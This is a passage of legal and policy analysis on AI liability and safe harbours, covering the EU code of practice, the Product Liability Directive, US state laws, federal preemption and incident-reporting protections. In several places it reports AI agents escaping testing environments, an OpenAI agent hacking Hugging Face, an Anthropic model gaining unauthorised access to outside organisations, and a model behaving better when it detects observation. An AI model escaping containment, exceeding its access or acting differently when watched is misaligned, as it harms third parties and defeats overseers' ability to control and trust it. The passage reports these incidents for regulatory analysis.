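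The discussions failed, at least in part, with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known signatories. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an investigation of both companies.

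In October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office's requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

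As of early December 2026, the only reported actions against signatories were requests for information. These requests do not mean that the Commission has found a violation, but they show that signing the code does not stop it from questioning a company after a serious incident.

A legal dispute could limit what the Commission can do. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover incidents during testing. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets the duty to report serious incidents broadly, to include cyberattacks related to a model and cases where a model copies itself out of the company's control. That interpretation does not settle whether the duty applies to a model that is not yet on the market.

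If the lawyers are right, the code has the same problem. The Commission insists that the code creates no duties beyond those in the Act, so the Commission could not fine a signatory merely for breaking a promise about testing that the Act does not require.

### Why signatories can still be sued

The code helps companies show the Commission that they comply with the AI Act, but it gives them no defence against claims for damages, which fall under different laws. The Commission's guidelines on the Act do not apply to other EU laws, "including on liability". A company could still tell a court that it followed the code, as an American company can with an industry standard, but the court would not have to accept this as proof that the company's product was safe.

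The EU is about to make some of these claims easier to win. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, requires member states to apply its rules to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product, a question American courts have yet to settle. Liability is strict, but an injured person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the injury.

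A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must presume a defect in three situations:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that aims to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered; or
- the product obviously malfunctions in normal use.

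If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, even after the company has disclosed its evidence, the court presumes it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose the epilepsy death behind the California lawsuit had happened in France, after OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT in 2027. If the parents presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court could order OpenAI to hand over its test records. If they could not trace how the model had produced the tapering schedule, they could cite its complexity and ask the court to presume a defect. Gabriel Weil's worry that causation will defeat many American claims would have less force in this case.

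The parents might still lose. The directive's preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product, so OpenAI could argue that the schedule was only information. Courts have not yet decided when harmful advice from a chatbot counts as a defect in the software. The company could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has excluded this defence.

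Signing the code would do little to protect OpenAI in this case. The directive excuses a company if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, but the code is not a legal requirement. The parents could even use the test reports that OpenAI wrote to satisfy the code as evidence. If the Commission had already found that OpenAI violated Article 55, the parents could ask the court to presume a defect, although it is unclear whether courts will treat Article 55 as a product safety rule. Breaking a promise in the code would not trigger the presumption by itself, because the code is voluntary.

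Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work, so the hospital chain in the malware example could not use it to recover its own losses. Patients could argue that a model with a weak misuse filter was defective, and the criminal's involvement would not by itself reduce the developer's liability.

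The hospitals would have to sue under ordinary national law, usually by proving fault. The EU had planned to make such claims easier too. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, once a claimant had proved the company's fault, the court would also have presumed that it influenced what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

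The withdrawal removed one way in which a breach of the AI Act could have helped victims in court. But it did not give signatories any immunity, and injured people in Europe keep whatever claims they have under national law and the new directive. The European arrangement therefore takes less from victims than the American bills would, because the Commission scrutinizes cooperating companies less but does not limit anyone's right to compensation.

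### Is the code voluntary in practice?

Critics can fairly argue that the code is voluntary in name only. A company that does not sign it must still satisfy the same regulator, answer more questions and perhaps explain every difference between its own measures and the code. If the code goes further than the Act, as Meta claims, this pressure could lead companies to accept duties that legislators never approved.

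The European Commission says that the code "does not impose obligations" and only helps companies meet duties they already have. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI accepted one chapter and rejected two. Neither broke the law by doing so.

This reply is legally correct but does not fully answer the complaint. Suppose the code asks for an outside evaluation that a developer considers unnecessary under Article 55. The developer can decline to sign and rely on its own testing, but the AI Office will probably assess that testing by comparing it with the code. The developer could challenge a fine in court, where a judge would apply the Act and not the code, but few companies would want to go that far to avoid a single evaluation.

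The pressure to sign depends on how differently the AI Office treats companies outside the code. Christoph pointed out before the office's powers took effect that visibly heavier scrutiny of Meta would give other companies a reason to sign. So far, the best-documented formal questioning has been of OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, because of what their models did. This record gives companies little reason to fear being punished for refusing to sign.

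### Is the code too lenient?

Other critics think the code and its enforcement are too weak. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for full enforcement of the code and the Act. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests.

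The code gives them some grounds for concern. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, although they must justify their choice. Some developers were also slow to meet simpler duties. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several major companies' disclosures about their training data remained vague. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, so the vagueness may be due more to the lack of enforcement than to the code.

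The Commission's best reply is that it can check companies' claims itself. Under the AI Act, it can examine a signatory's model, including its source code, appoint independent experts to help, and order the company to reduce a risk. Because following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, the Commission can also demand more from a company that has followed a weak part of it. Illinois SB 3444, by contrast, would have given companies legal protection for following protocols that no regulator could order them to change.

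The AI Office needs enough staff to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph notes that Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Outside evaluators cannot yet make up for the shortage. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission acknowledged that the field of outside evaluation was still developing and that evaluators' methods might be inconsistent at first.

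The AI Office has so few staff that it has good reason to rely on signatories' own reports and reserve its closest checks for cases that look dangerous. It could then easily miss a bug like the one in the biological weapons example.

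## Meeting one set of rules by following another

Experts wrote the EU's code of practice to fit one law. Some American states instead let companies rely on general standards that other bodies wrote. OpenAI has asked California to go further and treat companies that sign the EU code, or a testing agreement with a federal agency, as complying with state law. In Congress, negotiators have considered overriding state AI laws while imposing federal safety duties.

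### Ohio's cybersecurity defence

The state AI laws follow a pattern from cybersecurity. In 2018 Ohio passed its Data Protection Act, which gives a business an affirmative defence when people sue it over stolen personal data. To qualify, the business must have a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, according to the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*. It can choose from several NIST publications, the ISO 27000 family of standards and a few others. A hospital or bank can instead follow the federal security rules that already apply to it.

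Suppose hackers steal patient records from a chain of clinics in Ohio, and the patients sue for negligence. The clinics win if they prove that they had a suitable security programme and followed it, even if a jury would have expected more. If the programme promised to install security updates within 30 days and staff took 90 days to install one, the defence would probably fail. The patients could also sue for breach of contract, because the defence covers only tort claims.

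No official approves the programme beforehand, so a court has to decide after a breach whether it was good enough. The court considers the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better tools, so a small clinic can have a simpler programme than a large hospital. This flexibility makes it less expensive to qualify for the defence, but it also makes it harder for a business to know in advance whether its programme will qualify.

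When a framework's publisher revises it, the law requires businesses to comply with the new version within a year to keep the defence.

Utah and Connecticut passed their own versions of Ohio's law in 2021, though Connecticut's protects companies only from punitive damages. Massachusetts and New York instead require businesses that handle personal information to have written security programmes. *Ohio's Data Protection Act*, an analysis from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that Ohio's approach depends on whether businesses think the legal defence is worth the cost of a programme, which can be high.

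No study appears to have measured whether Ohio's law led more businesses to adopt these frameworks or reduced the number of breaches. The effect would be hard to isolate, since insurers, customers and government contracts also encourage businesses to adopt them. Legislators who copy the law for AI therefore lack evidence that its incentive works.

They also have weaker frameworks to build on. Cybersecurity standards contain many specific controls, such as rules about who can open which files. In its AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2023, NIST asks organisations to identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems, but sets no limit on how dangerous a system can be.

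### Texas and the NIST framework

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits a short list of practices, such as building an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, although agencies that license businesses can add their own sanctions afterwards.

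Lawyers disagree about what a company gains by following NIST's guidance. DLA Piper (2025) lists substantial compliance with NIST's profile for generative AI, a companion to the main framework, as a safe harbour in its own right. Under the narrower reading in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, the company must also have discovered the violation itself.

The narrower reading fits the text better. The Act protects a defendant that "discovers a violation" through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. It mentions NIST only as a condition on the internal review.

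Suppose an engineer at a company that makes hiring software deliberately builds a filter that rejects applicants of one religion. If the company follows the NIST profile and finds the filter in an internal review, it is not liable. If the attorney general finds out first, through a rejected applicant's complaint, the company is protected on DLA Piper's reading but probably not on the narrower one.

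The disagreement matters less because the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. A company that fixes the problem, documents the repair and changes its policies pays nothing. The NIST clause is therefore useful mainly for violations a company cannot fix.

The clause's one clear merit is that it rewards a company for finding its own violations. But the legislature seems to have forgotten to require the company to fix them. Read literally, the Act protects a company that discovers a violation in testing and does nothing about it, though a court might well refuse to read it that way.

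The Act also contains a rebuttable presumption that a company "used reasonable care as required under this chapter". Companies get this presumption without doing anything, so it gives them no reason to follow a framework. Its purpose is also unclear, because nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care, and most of the prohibitions depend on what the company intended.

### Colorado's presumption and its repeal

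The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It applied to developers and the businesses that used their systems, and gave them two kinds of protection.

A company that met the law's detailed requirements, including documentation and impact assessments, would get a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. These requirements were compulsory, so the presumption rewarded companies for obeying the law rather than for accepting voluntary governance.

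The law also had an affirmative defence that relied partly on voluntary standards. A company could defeat the attorney general's claim by proving that it had found and fixed the violation, and that it otherwise followed both NIST's framework and an ISO standard for managing AI. It could substitute another recognised framework if that was at least as strict as the law. Unlike Texas, Colorado required the company to fix the violation as well as find it.

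Both protections applied only when the attorney general sued. If a bank's AI system rejected a woman's loan application because of her sex, she could still sue under existing discrimination law, and the bank could not use the presumption against her.

The presumption did not persuade companies to accept the law. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the governor and other leaders called for changes as soon as the law passed, and that legislators twice tried and failed to reform it before delaying it until 30 June 2026. A working group that the governor set up then proposed a replacement, which the legislature adopted almost word for word and the governor signed on 14 May 2026.

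Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser had meanwhile confirmed that he would not enforce the old law that summer. Nobody else could enforce it, so the presumption has apparently never come before a court.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of reasonable care and, with it, the presumption that a company took such care. Developers must instead explain their systems to the businesses that use them, and those businesses must tell people when AI has influenced an important decision. Anyone who receives an unfavorable decision can ask for corrections to their data and, where commercially reasonable, for a person to review the decision.

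Complying with the new law is expressly no defence under any other law. Companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation, until that provision expires in 2030, but the attorney general can sue immediately over knowing or repeated violations. Developers also get some protection in discrimination suits, without having to adopt a framework or pass an audit. They are liable only if the customer used the system in a way the developer had intended or advertised.

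Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### Utah's defence for mental-health chatbots

Utah asks companies for much more specific safety work. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), suppliers of chatbots that offer something like therapy have an affirmative defence if they write a detailed safety policy, file it with the state, follow it, and keep records about how they built the chatbot.

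The policy must describe how the supplier involves licensed therapists, responds in real time when a user is in danger, and puts users' mental health ahead of profit. It must also explain how the supplier tests that the chatbot poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed human. NIST's framework contains no comparable benchmark. To test this properly, a supplier would have to find out how often human therapy harms patients and then run trials large enough to compare the chatbot with human therapists.

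The law doesn't require officials to judge whether the policy is good. They receive it with a fee, and the supplier has to defend it only if the state later brings a case. As with Illinois SB 3444, a company has some reason to keep its promises vague, though Utah's list of 15 required procedures limits how vague they can be.

The defence is also narrow, covering only violations of Utah's bans on unlicensed practice and unprofessional conduct in its professional licensing law. This could matter a lot to a chatbot company, since a finding that its product practises therapy without a licence might end its business in the state. But the defence does not cover the privacy, advertising and disclosure rules in the Act that created it, so a supplier with a fully compliant policy could still pay up to $2,500 each time its chatbot failed to disclose that it was an AI.

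The defence also does not apply to negligence. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager in Utah to take his own life, his parents could sue the supplier as they could in any other state, and either side could use the filed policy as evidence.

| Law | Who can bring the case | What the company must show | Effect on injured people's lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, cybersecurity | Anyone whose data hackers stole | It had a programme based on a recognised framework and followed it | Defeats tort claims |
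| Texas | Attorney general | It discovered the violation itself, for example by testing | None |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Attorney general | For the presumption, it met the law's own requirements; for the defence, it fixed the violation and followed a framework | None |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Attorney general | No framework defence | Limits developers' liability in some discrimination cases |
| Utah | State officials | It filed a detailed safety policy and followed it | None |

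Ohio is the only state here that rewards companies for following a framework by taking claims away from injured people. The AI versions take less from victims, but they offer frontier developers little. The largest Texas penalty for a violation that a company cannot fix is $200,000. In the earlier hospital example, joining an arrangement cost the developer $5 million a year, so it would have to avoid 25 maximum penalties every year to break even, and the hospitals could still sue it for $2 billion.

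### OpenAI's request to California

A company that operates in many places can face several sets of similar rules. In August 2025, while California was considering the frontier AI bill SB 53, OpenAI proposed a way to reduce this duplication. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked Governor Newsom to treat frontier developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU code, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

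This is deemed compliance. California would keep its law, but a company could satisfy it without doing what the law describes.

Lehane's best argument is that testing whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon may require classified information and specialists that a state agency does not have. A second test by California would probably be worse than the federal one and would take up the developer's staff time. Lehane also argued that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored them.

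The request would not have led OpenAI to do anything new. It had already announced that it would sign the EU code and had committed to working with CAISI, so it would have complied with California's requirements immediately. Other developers might have responded differently, such as Meta, which refused to sign the code and would have had a reason to reconsider or to make a federal agreement.

In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nomadsvagabonds called the proposal "regulatory arbitrage" that would weaken SB 53. That criticism is fair if the substitutes are weaker than the state's rules, which depends on what the substitutes cover and who enforces them.

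### Where the substitute falls short

OpenAI's letter described its work with CAISI as evaluations of capabilities related to national security. Suppose a developer agrees to let CAISI test whether its models can help with biological weapons, and the models pass. California also requires developers to plan for models that escape their control, and this developer has done nothing about that. Under OpenAI's proposal, it would still count as compliant with all of California's requirements.

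SB 53 and the EU code also direct information to different audiences. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, so that journalists, researchers and customers can read them. Under the EU code, a company reports mainly to the AI Office. If a signatory were excused from California's rules, it could disclose very little to the public in California even while reporting extensively to regulators in Brussels.

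Enforcement is a bigger problem, because CAISI works through voluntary agreements and cannot fine a company that breaks one. The European Commission could not fine developers until August 2026. If California had accepted the proposal when OpenAI made it, a developer could have signed the code, ignored it for almost a year and faced no penalty from either body. In its letter, OpenAI asked California to recognise companies "when they sign", and did not make recognition depend on keeping the promises.

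In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. By then, OpenAI had taken both of the steps in its letter. If California had accepted the proposal, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident to the state, however serious it was. California would have had to rely on the AI Office, whose authority over incidents during testing is disputed.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, contains a much narrower version of the idea that applies only to the duty to report critical safety incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow those requirements instead, and it violates California law if it doesn't.

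This design avoids both gaps. A weaker federal rule would not qualify, and California can punish a developer for breaking the federal rule it chose to follow, even if federal officials do nothing. The developer still does not have to write two different reports about the same incident. The EU code cannot qualify because it is not a federal document.

Colorado's 2024 law used a similar test for banks. A bank complied automatically if regulators examined it under AI rules that were at least as strict as Colorado's and required regular audits for discrimination. Texas has a looser test, under which a federally insured bank counts as meeting the state's ban on AI discrimination if it obeys banking law in general, whether or not that law addresses AI.

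OpenAI's two routes reappeared in Illinois SB 3444, the bill that would have shielded developers from negligence claims over the largest disasters. The stakes were higher there than in California, where the state loses some control over a company if it accepts a poor substitute, but injured people can still sue. Under the Illinois bill, the families of people killed in a biological attack could have lost their negligence claims because the developer had signed an agreement with a federal agency, even if nobody enforced the agreement.

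### Relief from state law

Congress could remove the duplication by overriding state laws (preemption). OpenAI proposed this in March 2025, asking the White House to protect AI companies from state AI rules if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. Each company could have accepted or declined, so preemption would have worked like the other protections in this field. The proposal was not a bill, and it did not settle which lawsuits injured people could still bring.

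Congress has not enacted that bargain, yet OpenAI had committed to federal testing by August, as its letter to Newsom shows. OpenAI may have hoped that cooperation would win it relief later, but it did not need relief before committing.

Later proposals in Congress would have bound all the leading developers, whether or not they agreed. In these proposals, preemption gives the industry a reason to support the law, or at least to stop fighting it. Any single company has less reason to do so, because a developer that lobbied against the bill would get the same relief as one that supported it.

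Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the House version on 4 June 2026. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits every six months, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports.

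The draft had stricter audit requirements than any state. Illinois requires audits once a year, and only from 2028. But if Congress had passed the draft that summer, the suspension of state laws would have lasted until mid-2029 and probably covered the first year of the Illinois audits, along with much of California's and New York's frontier laws. States also could not have responded to new dangers in AI development during those three years, which is a long time given how quickly the models change.

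House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in the Senate in September 2026. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require companies to design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

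The commerce secretary might be able to ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would be a stronger check than California or New York has, because neither state can stop a release over an inadequate safety plan.

The senators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests, and had published no text by mid-September. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

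### Whether injured people could still sue

For victims, the most important part of a preemption bill may be how it defines state law. Negligence law is state law, although judges made most of it. If Congress overrides only state statutes and regulations about AI, the hospitals in the malware example can still sue the developer for $2 billion. If it overrides every state "requirement" for AI development, the developer can argue that a negligence verdict would impose one by forcing the company to test its models differently.

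The US Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether a federal statute blocks lawsuits under state law. In 2002 it allowed a family's suit over a boat engine to proceed, because the federal statute overrode only a state "law or regulation" and expressly preserved liability under common law. In 2008 it blocked a patient's suit over a medical device, because a different federal statute overrode state "requirements", which the court took to include the duties behind a negligence claim.

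A bill to suspend laws on AI "development" could therefore have very different effects depending on its wording. Congress can avoid the problem by adding a savings clause, a provision that expressly preserves tort claims. Without one, companies and victims might spend years litigating whether Congress had granted immunity.

Even with a savings clause, a federal safety duty could change these lawsuits. If the commerce secretary reviewed a developer's safeguards and accepted them as reasonable, the developer would tell the jury so. On Geistfeld's account of how courts treat regulators' decisions, a judge might also defer to the secretary if the review had fully resolved the safety question. A brief look at the company's paperwork should not be enough for that deference.

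Preemption is also worth less to companies if they can escape state laws by other means. The Trump administration has issued an executive order challenging state AI laws, and a company can sue a state on its own, as xAI did in Colorado. The more these efforts succeed, the less reason the industry has to accept federal duties in exchange for preemption.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and Congress may be moving away from offering companies this kind of legal protection. Transformer reported that month on three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, including Trahan's revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

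## Protection for reporting incidents and joining supervised trials

Regulators and other developers can learn from an AI system's failure only if they hear about it. The company responsible usually knows the most, but its report can help others sue or punish it. Some governments therefore offer legal protection to companies that report problems. Others relax their rules for companies that test new products under supervision, in a regulatory sandbox.

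### Why companies hesitate to report

In 2026 OpenAI and other AI companies disclosed a series of cases in which their agents had broken out of testing environments. The companies often disclosed these incidents weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

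Existing reporting laws have gaps. California officials said the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation. Companies still largely decide what to report and when, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

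Companies may have delayed because they feared lawsuits, but they may instead have needed time to investigate or wanted to avoid bad publicity. Still, a company that reports a failure does take a legal risk. Suppose the developer in the hospital example discovers that its misuse filter ignores requests written in a certain format, and tells a federal agency. If a criminal has already used that format to attack the hospitals, the hospitals' lawyers will want the report as evidence that the filter was faulty, and perhaps that the developer knew about the fault before the attack.

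A legislature can reduce this risk by protecting the act of reporting, for example by making the report inadmissible in court. The hospitals could still sue, but they would have to prove their case with other evidence. The legislature can instead protect the company from the consequences of the failure itself, by reducing fines or barring lawsuits.

| Protection | Can the hospitals use the report in court? | Can a regulator fine the developer? | Can the hospitals sue over the attack? |
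|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | No | Yes, using other evidence | Yes, using other evidence |
| Reduced fines for reporting | Yes | Yes, but for less | Yes |
| Immunity for reported harm | There is no lawsuit to use it in | Depends on the statute | No |

Immunity for reported harm is the most generous of these protections and the most dangerous, because a company could carelessly cause a disaster and then escape liability by reporting it to the government. Two established American programmes, one for environmental violations and one for cybersecurity information, do not offer this immunity.

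### The EPA's audit policy

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. To qualify under the current version of its audit policy, issued in 2000, a company must disclose a violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it and normally correct it within 60 days. It must also cooperate with the EPA and take steps to prevent a repeat.

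EPA penalties combine a charge for the seriousness of the violation with a charge that takes back whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. If a company found the violation through regular audits or a compliance system, EPA waives the charge for seriousness. If the company found it some other way, EPA reduces that charge by 75%. Say a factory saved $200,000 by delaying a repair and would ordinarily owe another $1 million for seriousness. If its own audit found the problem, it would pay $200,000 instead of $1.2 million. EPA also generally does not recommend criminal charges against companies that qualify.

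EPA's policy excludes violations that a company found through monitoring the law already required, or disclosed only when inspectors or a plaintiff were about to find them. It also excludes repeat violations, violations of a court order or settlement, and violations that caused serious actual harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger.

This last exclusion gives companies a reason to look for problems early. Under a similar policy for AI, the developer in the hospital example could get relief if it found and fixed its faulty filter before anyone was hurt, but not after the attack. But a developer that discovers the fault only after the attack has less reason to report it.

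The policy does not affect lawsuits. People can still sue a factory that polluted their drinking water, and they can ask for its audit report as evidence. In the 1990s many states passed laws that kept environmental audits secret or protected companies that disclosed violations. EPA opposed keeping audits secret, partly because doing so could hide evidence of wrongdoing.

### Whether the audit policy worked

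A company that thinks only about fines will compare the reduced penalty for disclosing a violation with the average penalty it can expect if it stays silent. If inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering a violation that carries a $1 million penalty, staying silent costs an average of $200,000. Disclosing it for a 75% reduction costs $250,000, so the company stays silent. With that reduction, disclosure is cheaper only if the chance of getting caught is above 25%. With a complete waiver, it is cheaper if there is any chance of getting caught.

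The evidence fits the idea that companies disclose more when they expect inspectors to catch them. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the EPA had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Leniency therefore works best alongside a credible threat of enforcement, and a government that stops inspecting companies should expect fewer disclosures.

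*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies disclosed under EPA's self-audit policy with those that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often involved paperwork than pollution. Disclosing them can still be useful, since a missing chemical inventory can matter to firefighters, but the finding suggests that the policy is weakest for the violations that regulators most want to hear about.

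*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), a later study, was more encouraging. It found that companies that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. The results suggest that regulators were reasonable to shift their attention away from these companies. But companies choose whether to disclose, so those that do may have been planning to improve anyway.

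### The 2015 cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies monitor their own networks and share "cyber threat indicators", such as a hacker's method for getting past a security control, with each other or with the government. A company that follows the Act's rules is immune from lawsuits over the monitoring and sharing, but not over the harm from the attack itself. One of these rules requires the company to remove, from what it shares, personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

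The Act also removes several other reasons for a company's lawyers to object. A company does not give up legal privilege or trade secret protection by sharing an indicator, and competitors do not break antitrust law by exchanging indicators. The public cannot get the information through freedom of information requests. Regulators generally cannot use it to take enforcement action against the company's lawful activities.

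Suppose an AI agent breaks out of its developer's test environment and gets into another company's servers by exploiting an unknown software flaw. The developer can tell the government and other companies how the agent did it, and nobody can sue it for sharing that information. But the company whose servers the agent entered can still sue over the break-in, and the Act would not protect the developer if it had been careless about containing the agent.

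This division is attractive for AI because it encourages companies to share information without taking compensation away from victims. But the information must concern cybersecurity, so a developer that discovers its model giving out dangerous biological advice has no threat indicator to share, even if a warning would help its competitors.

Legal protection has not guaranteed that companies share much. The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated system for exchanging indicators under the Act. Its inspector general found that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one major contributor stopped sharing over security concerns. The protection did not change during that time, so sharing also depends on other things, including how well the government runs the system.

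### The law's uncertain future

Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years and has not agreed on a long-term renewal. According to The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026), the Act lapsed during the 2025 government shutdown and again in January 2026. Congress later revived it, and in September 2026 moved its expiry date to 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

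As of 8 December, Congress had not yet extended the Act past that date. A stopgap spending bill introduced in the House that day would extend it, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035.

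The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the outgoing Republican chair of the Senate homeland security committee. He insists that any long-term renewal include a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). That dispute has little to do with whether companies should share information about hackers.

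The lapses matter because companies need time to build a system for sharing information. A bank's lawyers might approve automatic sharing if they expected the protection to last ten years, but they would be less willing if it might lapse in three months and they would then have to review each exchange again. An AI company offered protection for incident reports would have the same worry, especially if the protection depended on an agency's policy rather than a statute.

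### Adapting these models to AI audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors check frontier developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to the companies' unpublished information. They describe four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that would work even if a company tried to deceive its auditors. They also suggest adapting legal protections from other fields so that developers have less to fear from audit findings.

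Auditors with that much access would put many problems in writing. A developer that expects a jury to see the report might restrict what the auditors can see or ask them to report their worst findings orally. A safe harbour for problems that the developer promptly discloses and fixes would give it less reason to do this.

A direct copy of EPA's policy would be worth little to frontier developers, however, because they face small fines in the United States. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. In the hospital example, suppose that disclosing an audit finding would raise the developer's chance of losing the $2 billion lawsuit from 30% to 35%. With a 1% yearly chance of an attack, this adds $1 million a year to its expected liability:

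1% × 5% × $2 billion = $1 million

Waiving the maximum fine would then let the developer break even, but only if the state was otherwise certain to discover the violation. The developer would also need some protection in the lawsuit.

That protection need not stop the hospitals from getting compensation. Under US federal evidence rules, plaintiffs generally cannot use a repair that a defendant made after an injury to prove it was careless. A legislature could write a similar rule for AI. If a developer reported an incident promptly and fixed the flaw, the hospitals could still recover their losses but could not use the report to argue for punitive damages. This would address Ketan Ramakrishnan's worry that punitive damages discourage companies from investigating.

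EPA's condition that companies correct the violation is also harder to apply to AI. A factory owner can show inspectors a new valve, and an AI developer can repair a faulty filter and test it again. But if auditors find that a model behaves better when it detects that it is being observed, the developer may not know how to fix the problem or prove that it is fixed. A legislature could ask the developer to limit how customers use the model until auditors are satisfied.

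If legislators kept EPA's exclusion for monitoring that the law already requires, a developer would get no protection for problems found in compulsory audits, such as those in the Illinois law. It could still earn protection through extra testing of its own, which seems fair because the company would be doing more than the law required.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration has recently moved from demanding incident reports to offering protection for some of them. In September 2026 Trump signed an accord on advanced AI with the heads of leading AI companies. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, says the accord includes six frontier developers. Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests that companies face no legal penalty for breaking it. It also does not appear to protect them from lawsuits.

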